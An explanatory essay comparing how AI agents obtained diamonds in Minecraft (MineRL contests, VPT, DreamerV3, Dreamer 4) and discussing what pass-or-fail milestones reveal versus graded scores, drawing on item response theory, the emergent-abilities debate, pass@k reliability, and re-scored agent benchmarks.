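A team called X3 won the research track with 76.97 points, nearly double the previous year's best valid score, but did not obtain a diamond. Its agent used one network to choose sub-tasks and others to carry them out. WinOrGoHome won the introductory track with 645.55 points and 21 diamonds in 100 attempts.

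The diamonds themselves contributed

$$\frac{21 \times 1{,}024}{100} \approx 215$$

points to that average, or about a third of it. The rest came from items on the way. Even the 79 attempts that ended without a diamond earned about 400 points each.

The average score of 645.55 alone shows that the agent found diamonds, because an agent that finds none cannot average more than 547. But an agent could get the same score by finding a diamond in anywhere from 10 to 41 of 100 attempts, depending on how well it did in the others.

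WinOrGoHome's agent learned by reinforcement learning. To help it, the team designed 20 useful actions, blocked some of them when they made no sense, and wrote a more detailed reward system. The team trained the agent on about 2.5 billion frames, which is nearly four years of continuous play and about 300 times the research track's limit.

X3 came second in the introductory track with 442.38 points. Its agent followed hand-written rules at every stage except chopping trees, which it learned partly from human examples. It recognised certain blocks by their colour. Kanervisto and colleagues report that the agent made an iron pickaxe in 70% of runs and got a diamond in 10%. Those rates would average at least 485 points, more than the entry scored, so they probably come from a different set of runs. The agent could obtain diamonds even though it had learned only one of the steps.

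The two teams also competed in both tracks, so their scores give a rough measure of how much the rules mattered. WinOrGoHome scored 645.55 without the restrictions and 22.97 with them, while X3 scored 442.38 and 76.97. The teams swapped places, so the winner depended on the rules as well as the task.

Kanervisto and colleagues give several reasons why diamonds appeared only on the easier track. One is that some vital actions are rare. To make a wooden pickaxe, an agent must craft a table, put it down, look at it and then choose the right crafting action, but only once per attempt. A learning agent therefore sees few examples of success, whereas a programmer can write the crafting step as a single if-then rule. Chopping down a tree, however, is easier to learn than to write as a rule, because the agent has to find a tree and walk up to it. The organisers also suspected that 8 million frames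 might be too few, and Minecraft runs too slowly for teams to try many variations.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, cite two projects outside the contest that had obtained diamonds slightly earlier, in 2020. They used simplified actions and succeeded in about 0.1% of 15-minute attempts.

### VPT: learning from videos

VPT was OpenAI's attempt to use the huge supply of Minecraft videos on the web. Such videos show what happened in the game but not which keys the player pressed, so an agent cannot imitate them directly. Baker and colleagues got around this in stages:

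1. They paid people to play while software recorded the screen, keyboard and mouse.
2. They trained a network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to work out which action a player had taken from the frames before and after it. It identified keypresses with 90.6% accuracy.
3. They used this network to label about 70,000 hours of web video, then trained a second network to predict the player's next action from the past alone. That network could play the game.
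4. They trained it further on videos of the early part of the game, and finally by reinforcement learning.

Labelling a player's actions in a video is much easier than playing, because the labeller can see later frames. If a block is whole in one frame and gone a moment later, the player was probably digging. An agent playing the game has to choose its next action without seeing what follows.

The agent used a mouse and keyboard, as people do. To craft an item, it had to open the crafting menu and drag items into the right slots, whereas the contest agents had needed one action. It also had to hold down the attack button to break a block. Collecting a log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even when the agent is facing a tree. An agent that chooses at random whether to attack, with equal chances, will manage this about once in 10<sup>18</sup> tries. When the researchers ran reinforcement learning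 from random weights, the agent never learned to collect logs reliably.

The agent's goal was to craft a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which takes three diamonds and two sticks. OpenAI made the task manageable by rewarding the agent for each item in the sequence. The full agent obtained diamonds in almost 20% of attempts and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Its developers called the diamond rate human-level.

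The agent's progress depended heavily on its training before reinforcement learning. Without the extra training on early-game videos, it learned to mine iron ore and build a furnace but never to smelt the ore. The researchers also penalised the agent for drifting too far from the behaviour it had learned from people. Without this penalty, it collected only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, probably because it forgot skills it needed later before it could use them.

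Rewarding intermediate items has a drawback, too. The quickest way to collect stone after making a wooden pickaxe is to dig straight down, but that leaves behind the crafting table, and the agent needs a table to make a stone pickaxe. Following the reward for stone therefore makes it harder to learn to make the stone pickaxe.

### DreamerV3: no human examples

DreamerV3, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, obtained diamonds without recordings of human play. It learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. A second network estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and a third chooses the actions. The world model learns from the agent's play, and the other two networks then train on short sequences that the world model generates, so the agent gets a lot of training out of each hour in the game. The same settings also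 worked on more than 150 other tasks.

Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents on Minecraft, each on one GPU for nine days and 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. All ten found at least one diamond during training. By the end, they obtained a diamond in 0.4% of attempts.

The agents played an easier version of the game than VPT did. They crafted items with single actions, as in the contests, and received their inventory as numbers. Blocks also broke faster than usual. In the *Nature* version of the paper, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) explain that an agent choosing its actions partly at random could not feasibly learn to hold a button for hundreds of steps. They regard the faster digging as a way to concentrate on the game's essential challenges.

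These aids may have been necessary for finding a diamond, but they weren't enough on their own. The best evidence is a comparison with three other learning algorithms, which the researchers tuned and ran for the same number of steps. None of the three found a diamond. On a scale that gives about one point for each of the twelve items, DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 and the others averaged between 5.1 and 7.1.

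The *Nature* paper contrasts DreamerV3's single GPU with the 720 GPUs that VPT used for nine days. That comparison is slightly off because the VPT figure is for OpenAI's largest imitation model, while the agent that found diamonds started from a model about half that size. That agent then needed another six days of reinforcement learning on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs. DreamerV3 used far less computing either way, but its controls were also easier to learn.

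### Dreamer 4: no practice in the game

Dreamer 4 went back to learning from human recordings, but without any practice in the game itself. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on the 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had recorded for VPT. They had robots in mind, since learning by trial and error can be slow and unsafe with a half-trained robot.

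The world model first learned to predict the recorded video from the players' actions. The agent then learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks and to predict when a task was complete. Finally, it practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model. This training only works if the imagined game behaves sufficiently like the real one. In a separate test, a person playing inside the model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. But the model had only 9.6 seconds of memory, and items in the inventory sometimes changed or became unclear.

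Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in seven of 1,000 attempts (0.7%), each lasting 60 minutes in the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of attempts and an iron pickaxe in 29%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general model trained on text and images, learned from the same recordings by imitation alone and made an iron pickaxe in 11%. The practice inside the world model helped most with the hardest items.

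Dreamer 4 used a mouse and keyboard, but a fixed sequence of prompts gave it each sub-task in turn, so it did not have to plan the order of the steps.

Hafner and colleagues write that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than the version of VPT that learned only from recordings. They count 270,000 hours of web video for VPT, but Baker and colleagues trained it on the roughly 70,000 hours left after filtering out unsuitable footage, which makes the ratio about 28.

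### The three results side by side

| | VPT (2022) | DreamerV3 (2023) | Dreamer 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples | 1,962 hours of recorded play and about 70,000 hours of web video | None | 2,541 hours of recorded play |
| Practice in the game | About 194,000 hours | About 1,400 hours | None |
| Computing | 80 GPUs and 56,719 other processors for 6 days, after training on video | 1 GPU for 9 days | 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips |
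| Length of an attempt | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified, with one-step crafting | Mouse and keyboard |
| Aids during play | None | Faster block breaking, inventory as numbers | Prompts for each sub-task |
| Intermediate rewards | For each item, larger for later ones | +1 for each of 12 items | For each of 20 tasks, inside the world model |
| Attempts with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

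After 2022, researchers tried to reach the same goal with less of something that earlier agents had needed, rather than to raise the success rate. The lower success rates in the last row therefore don't mean that the field went backwards. Ranked by success rate alone, the winner of the 2021 introductory track, with 21 diamonds in 100 attempts of 15 minutes, would be slightly above VPT.

Each project's scientific claim is therefore about the conditions under which its agent obtained the diamond. VPT showed that an agent can learn to play with human controls from ordinary videos. DreamerV3 showed that an agent can learn to obtain a diamond without seeing a person do it. Dreamer 4 showed that an agent can obtain one without practising in the real game. The diamond is evidence that each method worked on a long and difficult task, but a summary such as "AI finds a diamond in Minecraft" omits the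 conditions that made each result new.

The different conditions also limit how far the claims can be combined. DreamerV3 learned without human examples, but its controls were simplified. With a mouse and keyboard, Baker and colleagues could not get reinforcement learning from scratch even to collect logs reliably. DreamerV3 uses a different algorithm and might have done better with those controls, but its result does not show whether it would. Dreamer 4 used a mouse and keyboard, but it also learned from human examples. None of the three obtained a diamond by learning from scratch with human controls.

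All of these agents, and the contest entries that used reinforcement learning, received rewards for items or tasks on the way to the diamond. Someone who knew the route had to list those steps. DreamerV3 had no recordings of people playing, but it did have a human-made list of the twelve items that mattered. The yes-or-no goal was useful for judging the agents, but their training depended on graded rewards.

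### Why use such a goal?

A yes-or-no goal is clear, easy to check and hard to dispute. Minecraft players know what a diamond is, and software can look for one in the inventory. This let the organisers of the 2021 contest handle 1,190 submissions. A sister contest that year, BASALT, set Minecraft tasks without a reward function and needed people to rate how well the agents had done.

The goal also stays the same from year to year. Guss and colleagues kept the diamond as the goal for 2020 partly for that reason, and because nobody had reached it. Because there is no opponent, nobody has to decide whether a match was fair, as people had to for AlphaStar's early wins.

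Even a yes-or-no check for a diamond can give the wrong result. Hafner and colleagues played the original MineRL environment themselves and found that it ended an attempt as soon as the agent broke diamond ore. Because the diamond sometimes falls to the ground and the player has to pick it up, many successful attempts ended without the reward. They fixed this for DreamerV3. If the contests had the same fault, some of their agents may have mined diamonds that were never counted.

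An item in the inventory also doesn't prove that the agent followed the intended route. Hafner and colleagues report that the VPT agent trained only on recordings got small amounts of iron from treasure chests and exploding monsters, although it rarely progressed beyond sticks. Such shortcuts matter little when an agent regularly completes all the steps, but they could matter a lot when success is rare.

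Most of the work, however, went into checking whether teams had met the conditions. In 2019 a committee had to read the teams' code for hand-written behaviour, which took longer than the organisers had expected. The team that originally won in 2020, with more than 70 points, later lost its place for breaking the rules. Neither problem concerned what the agents had collected. If the scientific claim depends on how an agent reached the goal, an easy test of whether it reached the goal covers only part of what needs checking.

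X3's mostly hand-written agent obtained diamonds in 2021, before VPT or DreamerV3. Voyager, a 2023 agent, uses a language model to call commands from MineFlayer, a set of ready-made controls for Minecraft bots. Hafner and colleagues say that it obtains items about as advanced as DreamerV3's. These programs are useful evidence that a milestone is achievable and of how much a programmer's knowledge of the game can contribute, but they reveal little about learning because people supplied much of the skill.

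The same would be true of a harder milestone, such as killing the Ender Dragon, the boss a player must defeat to reach Minecraft's credits. Killing the dragon is as easy to verify as obtaining a diamond, but it would support different claims depending on whether it was done by a script that follows a known route to the dragon, an agent that imitates thousands of hours of video or an agent that learns from scratch.

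## What a pass-or-fail result records and what it discards

Checking an agent's inventory for a diamond gives one yes or no per attempt, regardless of how the agent learned to play. The result is informative only if it was hard to predict. Most people would expect an expert to find a diamond and a beginner to fail, so they learn little about either player when that happens.

### How much one attempt reveals

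Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities with tests, has a standard model for this. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*. The chance of passing a task is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task and *a* is the steepness of the curve. Ability and difficulty share one scale, so the chance is 50% when they are equal. With *a* = 1, an agent one unit above the task's difficulty passes 73% of the time, and an agent three units above it passes 95% of the time.

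A second formula gives the Fisher information, which measures how much one result narrows down θ:

$$I = a^2 P(1 - P)$$

With *a* = 1, an attempt gives 0.25 units of information when ability equals difficulty, but only about 0.045 when ability is three units higher. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that information is highest when a model is about equally likely to solve a task or fail it, and low when either result is very likely.

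Information adds up across attempts, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. After 100 attempts at a task that matches the agent's ability, the total is 25 and the standard error is 0.2 units. For the same precision, an agent three units above the task would need about 550 attempts, and an agent five units above would need about 3,800.

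An attempt reveals even less if an agent can pass without the skill. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson et al., 2026) describes a version of the model with a floor *c*, the success rate of someone with none of the ability. A multiple-choice question with four options has a floor of about 25%, because people can guess. At the point where half of test-takers know the answer, this floor removes 40% of the question's information. The floor for a diamond is close to zero, since pressing random buttons almost never produces one. It is higher for iron, which VPT's imitation-only agent sometimes picked up from treasure chests.

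The same formulas explain *saturation*, which is when a benchmark no longer separates the best systems. Once the tasks are far too easy for all the leading systems, those systems pass nearly every task, and each pass gives almost no information. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports this for two sets of safety tests, where most questions get safe answers from nearly all models. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) finds that many benchmark questions give almost no information about the weakest and strongest models, and people usually want to compare the strongest.

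A milestone is like a benchmark with a single question, so it stops distinguishing between systems once they reach it regularly. It also can't distinguish between them while none can reach it, as in the first two diamond contests.

### Why a range of opponents makes a scale

A game of StarCraft II also ends in a win or a loss, so one game is no more informative than one attempt at a diamond. StarCraft has a scale of skill because players face opponents of many strengths. Beating a weak opponent and losing to a strong one places a player somewhere between the two. The Elo formula is the same curve as the one above, with the opponent's rating as the difficulty. One unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points.

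Suppose a tester has time for five attempts. The tester can give an agent the same task of difficulty 0 five times, or give it five tasks with difficulties of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. With *a* = 1, the total information is:

| Agent's ability | Same task five times | Five different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Repeating one task gives more information than running five different tasks when the agent's ability is close to the repeated task's difficulty. But for an agent with an ability of 5, the repeated task gives almost no information, while the five different tasks still give half as much as they do for an agent with an ability of 0.

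Choosing tasks to suit the agent works better than either. Computerised adaptive testing does this by using the answers so far to pick the most informative next question. Battle.net's matchmaking tends to pair players with similar ratings to make games enjoyable. Games between such players are the hardest to predict, so their results are also more useful for estimating skill.

The scale can measure strength only up to the level of the opponents. In January 2019, AlphaStar won all ten of its private matches against professionals. If we treat its agents as one player, that record sets a rough lower limit on its strength but no upper limit. A player who wins 74% of such games would win ten in a row about once in twenty tries, while an unbeatable player would do it every time. The losses in AlphaStar's later record of 61 wins in 90 games allowed DeepMind to estimate a rating, even though that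 record looks less impressive than ten straight wins.

### How steady progress can look sudden

If an agent completes each of the twelve steps to a diamond with probability *q*, its diamond rate is *q*<sup>12</sup>. The table compares this rate with a graded score, the average number of items the agent obtains.

| Chance of completing each step | Average number of items, out of 12 | Attempts with a diamond |
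|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.02% |
| 80% | 3.7 | 7% |
| 90% | 6.5 | 28% |
| 95% | 8.7 | 54% |
| 99% | 11.2 | 89% |

Between 50% and 80%, the agent goes from one item to nearly four, while its diamond rate rises from almost zero to one in 15 attempts. Between 80% and 95%, the diamond rate rises almost eightfold, while the number of items little more than doubles. The agent has improved steadily, but a graph of its diamond rate would show a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb.

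The steps to a real diamond are not equally hard, which can also produce a jump. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of its attempts and found a diamond in 0.7%, so it succeeded in only about one in 40 of the attempts in which it had the pickaxe. If it learned to succeed in half of them, its diamond rate would rise to about 15%, even if it got no better at anything else.

### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

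Researchers have long argued about jumps like these in language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if small models lack it and large models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the small models' trend. The idea matters for safety because it suggests that a larger model could acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the reported jumps came from the way researchers scored the models. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer counts only when all *L* tokens are right, its accuracy is about *p<sup>L</sup>*. As with the diamond, *p* can rise smoothly while accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply. If the scorer instead counts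 the wrong tokens, the expected number is about *L*(1 − *p*), which falls steadily as *p* rises. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula wrongly assumes errors on different tokens are independent, but they found that it matched the published curves well.

They tested the argument in three ways:

- They rescored the arithmetic answers of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When they required the whole answer to be right, performance on four- and five-digit answers jumped at the largest model. When they counted wrong tokens in the same answers, it improved smoothly. They also used more test questions and found that even the smallest models sometimes got the whole answer right. The earlier tests had been too small to detect this.
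- They looked at claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the claims relied on one of two metrics, and both metrics give a question either full marks or none.
- They created a jump on purpose. As they enlarged a set of image-copying networks, the average error fell smoothly. But when they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

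The third test shows that a pass mark alone can create a jump, but not that pass marks created all the other jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that all-or-nothing scoring often measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but any partial credit for it would be arbitrary. Wei added that no one had yet managed to use a smooth metric to predict when the all-or-nothing score would rise, and that some tasks showed a sharp change even under softer metrics.

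*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises how Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps in BIG-Bench. Their emergence score divides a model family's total improvement by the typical improvement from one model size to the next. A family of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% gets an emergence score of 8.5, below the cut-off for an emergent ability, even though the last step is a jump of 70 points. The BIG-Bench analysis could therefore have missed some real jumps.

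*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides more evidence for real jumps. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models and compared them by training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. On eight of twelve test sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and maths problems, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the turning point remained when Du and colleagues used a continuous metric, the probability the models gave to the right answer.

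Some of the original critics later found smooth metrics less helpful than they had hoped. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines where predictability breaks down on multiple-choice tests. On one science test, the log-probability a model gave to the right answer closely tracked training compute for about 90% of questions. When they considered only the listed options, this fell to 40%, because the score then also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options, which can rise or fall as models grow. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, a continuous metric, did not solve this problem.

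Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) disagree with both camps in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Most studies train one model of each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. The models trained on sums of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40 digits. At many sizes they fell into two groups, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that had not. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous metric. The share of models in the successful group rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump simply because one model was in the failing group and the next was in the successful one.

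*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists when the metric, prompt or set of questions changes, and looking for a mechanism inside the model that explains it.

This is a reasonable resolution of the dispute, and it applies to game milestones too. The year an agent first obtained a diamond is a poor guide to how fast agents were improving, because they may have been obtaining the intermediate items steadily more often for years beforehand. But Wei's point also holds, because a player who needs a diamond has no use for an agent that reliably stops at an iron pickaxe.

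### "Has succeeded" and "usually succeeds"

The statement that an agent has obtained a diamond means that it succeeded at least once. Two measures from research on language models help to separate this from reliable success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability ρ, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - \rho)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \rho^k$$

Pass@*k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, and pass<sup>*k*</sup> is the chance that all *k* succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in 20 attempts, but has about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in all 20. It would need a success rate of about 97% to have an even chance of succeeding in all 20.

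In practice, testers do not know ρ. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimate of pass@*k* from *C* successes in *N* attempts:

$$1 - \binom{N - C}{k} \bigg/ \binom{N}{k}$$

The pass@*k* estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that include at least one success. With two successes in ten attempts, for example, the pass@3 estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

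According to *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), as *k* grows, pass@*k* increasingly measures whether an agent can ever succeed rather than how reliably it does. Reported milestones in Minecraft often show only that an agent can succeed. For example, all ten DreamerV3 agents found a diamond during training, but their success rate at the end was only 0.4%.

Recent language-model agents show the same gap. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test in which each model attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but solved only 17.6% on all 20 attempts, a measure called pass<sup>20</sup>. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass<sup>20</sup>, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success rate but second by pass<sup>20</sup>. The best model therefore depends on whether a user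 can try repeatedly and keep one good result, or needs every attempt to work.

The gap also appears with as few as three attempts. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts is typically a half to a third of the share solved in at least one. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately made some of the agents' tools fail. The share of tasks that agents passed at least once in three attempts stayed roughly the same, but the share they passed every time fell by up to 24 percentage points. If the researchers had reported only whether an agent ever succeeded, they would have missed most of the effect.

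When success is rare, the number of attempts can decide whether anyone sees it at all. A system with a 0.7% success rate has a chance of

$$(1 - 0.007)^{100} \approx 0.50$$

of showing no success in 100 episodes. A tester would need about 430 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A result of zero in 100 is also compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%, because a system with that rate would still fail every time in about one test out of twenty.

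This example only illustrates the arithmetic. It combines Dreamer 4's rate of 0.7% with the 100 attempts used in some of the contest evaluations, but Dreamer 4 and the contest entries played under different rules. The example therefore does not show how Dreamer 4 would have done in a contest, or that a team with no diamonds was merely unlucky.

### Re-scoring eight benchmarks

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that when leading systems become hard to tell apart, the cause is often the scoring rather than the tasks, though researchers usually respond by making a harder test. They re-scored released runs from eight benchmarks for AI agents and found two separate problems with pass-or-fail grading.

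A pass or a fail contains too little information to separate systems of similar ability. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix faults in real software. Dong and colleagues sorted its top ten agents into tiers, groups of agents whose scores are statistically indistinguishable. In September 2024, the top ten spanned 19.2 percentage points and three tiers. Two years later, they spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier. There were still unsolved tasks, since the ten agents together solved only 91% of them. But the largest gap between adjacent agents was 1.4 points, and the benchmark can reliably detect only gaps of about 6.3 points or more.

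The tests also passed some incorrect fixes. For the median agent, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the fixes that had originally passed. Among the top 30 agents, correcting these results reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had differed in score. Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours was already mostly noise.

Faulty checks can also affect which method wins. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined seven robot benchmarks and found 22 bugs. In one task, a robot had to put a shoe on a mat, and the checker rejected shoes that pointed right, although the instructions did not mention direction. Fixing this moved the standard program from three points behind a faster version to five points ahead. In another task, the checker passed a robot that knocked a bottle off the table, because the bottle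 happened to roll into the target area. A pass-or-fail result hides such errors, including the one in MineRL's diamond check, unless someone looks at what the agent did.

Another problem Dong and colleagues identify is that a run that barely reaches the reference, the human or expert performance used for comparison, gets the same pass as one that far exceeds it. Their clearest example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants look for the best solution they can find to a problem with no known perfect answer. Its official graded score separates the top ten models into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues scored the same runs only by whether they beat the median human contestant, all ten models fell into one tier. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and nearly half of all runs beat the median human, so the pass-or-fail results didn't distinguish between the strongest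 models.

They also tried two graded scores, one that gave partial credit up to the reference and one that continued beyond it. The results were mixed across the five benchmarks that had suitable data:

| Benchmark | Reference | Runs that beat it | Tiers with pass or fail | Tiers with credit up to the reference | Tiers with credit beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Median human | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
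| AlgoTune | Reference program | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | Expert's speedup | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | Gold medal | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | Human testers | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | Not available |

Graded credit helped clearly on ALE-Bench and slightly on AlgoTune. On MLE-bench, a set of data-science contests, pass-or-fail grading already separated the best models, and graded credit made them harder to tell apart because a few extreme results had too much influence. On METR's tasks, hardly any runs beat the human reference, so there was little extra performance to reward. On SWE-fficiency, which measures how much agents speed up software, partial credit for results below the reference was the most useful kind. That benchmark's official score is already graded, but it put all seven models in one tier because its averaging method lets failed tasks dominate. A graded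 score can be worse than pass or fail if it combines the tasks badly.

### Why a higher bar only moves the problem

Raising the pass mark on ALE-Bench can separate the best recent models, but it then fails to separate most earlier ones. Dong and colleagues compared pass marks on 46 models released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later. With the median human as the pass mark, the top ten later models tied. With the contest winner as the pass mark, those ten separated into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every contest. A pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models well put the later top ten back into one tier.

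This follows from the information formula, by which a pass-or-fail task is most informative about agents whose ability is close to its difficulty. Raising the bar increases the difficulty, *b*, which moves the peak in information to stronger agents without widening it. Setting each contest's bar at the point where half of the earlier models passed didn't separate the later models either. Using six bars per contest did separate them, for much the same reason that playing a range of opponents produces a scale in StarCraft.

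This evidence comes mostly from ALE-Bench, and Dong and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the release dates. They also kept the tasks the same, whereas a real new version of a benchmark usually adds tasks. Their result is a reason to avoid relying on one bar, but it doesn't show that writing harder tasks is a mistake.

They recommend a graded score called the clipped log-ratio. For a run that passes a basic validity check, it is

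$$s = \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J / J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}} / J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

Here *J* is the quantity the task measures, $J_{\text{base}}$ is a modest baseline and $J_{\text{ref}}$ is the human or expert reference. A run at the baseline scores 0 and a run at the reference scores 1. Runs better than the reference score more than 1, up to 3. An invalid run scores 0.

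For example, suppose we score agents by how quickly they find a diamond, with speed as *J*, 60 minutes as the baseline, and an experienced player's 20 minutes as the reference. The reference is three times as fast as the baseline, so each tripling of speed adds one point. An agent that takes 20 minutes scores 1, one that takes 6 minutes and 40 seconds scores 2, and one that takes 2 minutes and 13 seconds or less scores 3. A yes-or-no check would give all three the same result.

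The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score should not depend on the unit of measurement, and if one improvement doubles the speed and another triples it, the credit for both together should be the sum of their separate credits. Only a logarithm does this for a continuous score. It also keeps a few tasks from dominating. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks supplied 79% of a linear score but only 11% of the logarithmic one. The score is capped at 3 because a tiny improvement would otherwise earn a huge score on tasks whose reference is hardly better than the baseline.

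Some tests already measure the quantity and then discard it. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on computer work through text commands, is to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query but reports only whether it met a time limit. Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 such tasks with four models and kept the measurements. On one task, three of the models passed on every run, but the typical speedup was 10.9-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two. Each model had only three runs per task, so the evidence for large differences on particular tasks is stronger than the evidence for an overall ranking.

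Many tasks have no such number. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks compare a quantity with a limit, and Dong and colleagues found none that do in small samples from three other benchmarks. The diamond task has one, because a benchmark can also record the time taken. But speed would be of little use for agents like Dreamer 4, since more than 99% of Dreamer 4's attempts would score zero. It would become useful once agents regularly obtained diamonds and the yes-or-no result no longer separated them.

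### When people need a yes or no

Besides ranking AI systems, a test can help a company decide whether a system's work is good enough to use. That decision is yes or no, even if the quality of the work varies by degrees.

In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) gave three AI research agents 70 management-consulting tasks and gave each response both a score out of 100 and a pass-or-fail result. Each response went through about 15 automatic checks, and a former consultant rated it from 0 to 3 on five criteria, such as accuracy and reasoning. The score combined the checks and the ratings. To pass, a response had to meet at least 80% of its checks and average at least 2.5 on the ratings, with no zeros.

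| Agent | Average score out of 100 | Responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | 61.4 | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.6 | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.5 | 12.9% |

The three agents were statistically tied on acceptance rate, but o3 had a clearly higher average score than Claude. Asthana and colleagues conclude that the graded score is more informative for research, while the accept-or-reject result is the relevant one for deciding whether an agent is ready for use. A research team can learn from the 23-point gap between o3 and Claude, but the gap would matter much less to a consulting firm, which would have to reject or redo more than four in five reports from any of the three agents.

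They also show why partial credit can mislead a buyer. In one task, a single wrong revenue figure would have led a packaging company to commit about €4.5 billion. A report with that error might pass most of the checks and still be worse than no report.

The graded score also has a weakness, because someone has to decide how to combine its parts. Asthana and colleagues gave a response zero overall if it scored zero on any criterion. Without that rule, the gap between o3 and Claude shrinks from 23 points to 11. The acceptance standard also requires judgement, but a firm can set it according to how much harm a bad report would do.

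## Whether either result shows general capability

People often treat success in a difficult game as a sign that a system is capable in general. That inference depends on four claims:

1. The system reached the target.
2. Reaching the target takes a broadly useful ability, such as planning, exploring or adapting.
3. The system reached the target by using that ability.
4. The ability carries over to other tasks.

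There is little doubt that AlphaStar's agents qualified for the Grandmaster league and that several programs obtained diamonds in Minecraft. Whether these results show general capability depends on *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. AlphaStar's rating is a good measure of how well it played StarCraft II against strangers online, but a much less certain measure of strategic reasoning.

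### What the targets require

If a program can reach a target without a certain ability, reaching the target is poor evidence of that ability. X3's mostly hand-written agent obtained diamonds by following a route its programmers already knew, so obtaining one doesn't by itself show that an agent can plan.

A fixed script is a less plausible way to reach Grandmaster, because the opponent is trying to disrupt it. But the agent that only copied people already ranked above 84% of players. It may have absorbed some strategic understanding by learning to predict what good players do, but a player can evidently get far in StarCraft II by doing what a good human would probably do next. The improvement from there to the top 0.2% came from league training, so it is better evidence of something beyond copying.

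### How the agents succeeded

Even if a task normally takes planning, the agent may get the plan from elsewhere. Dreamer 4 got it from the prompts, and VPT could learn the order of the steps from video.

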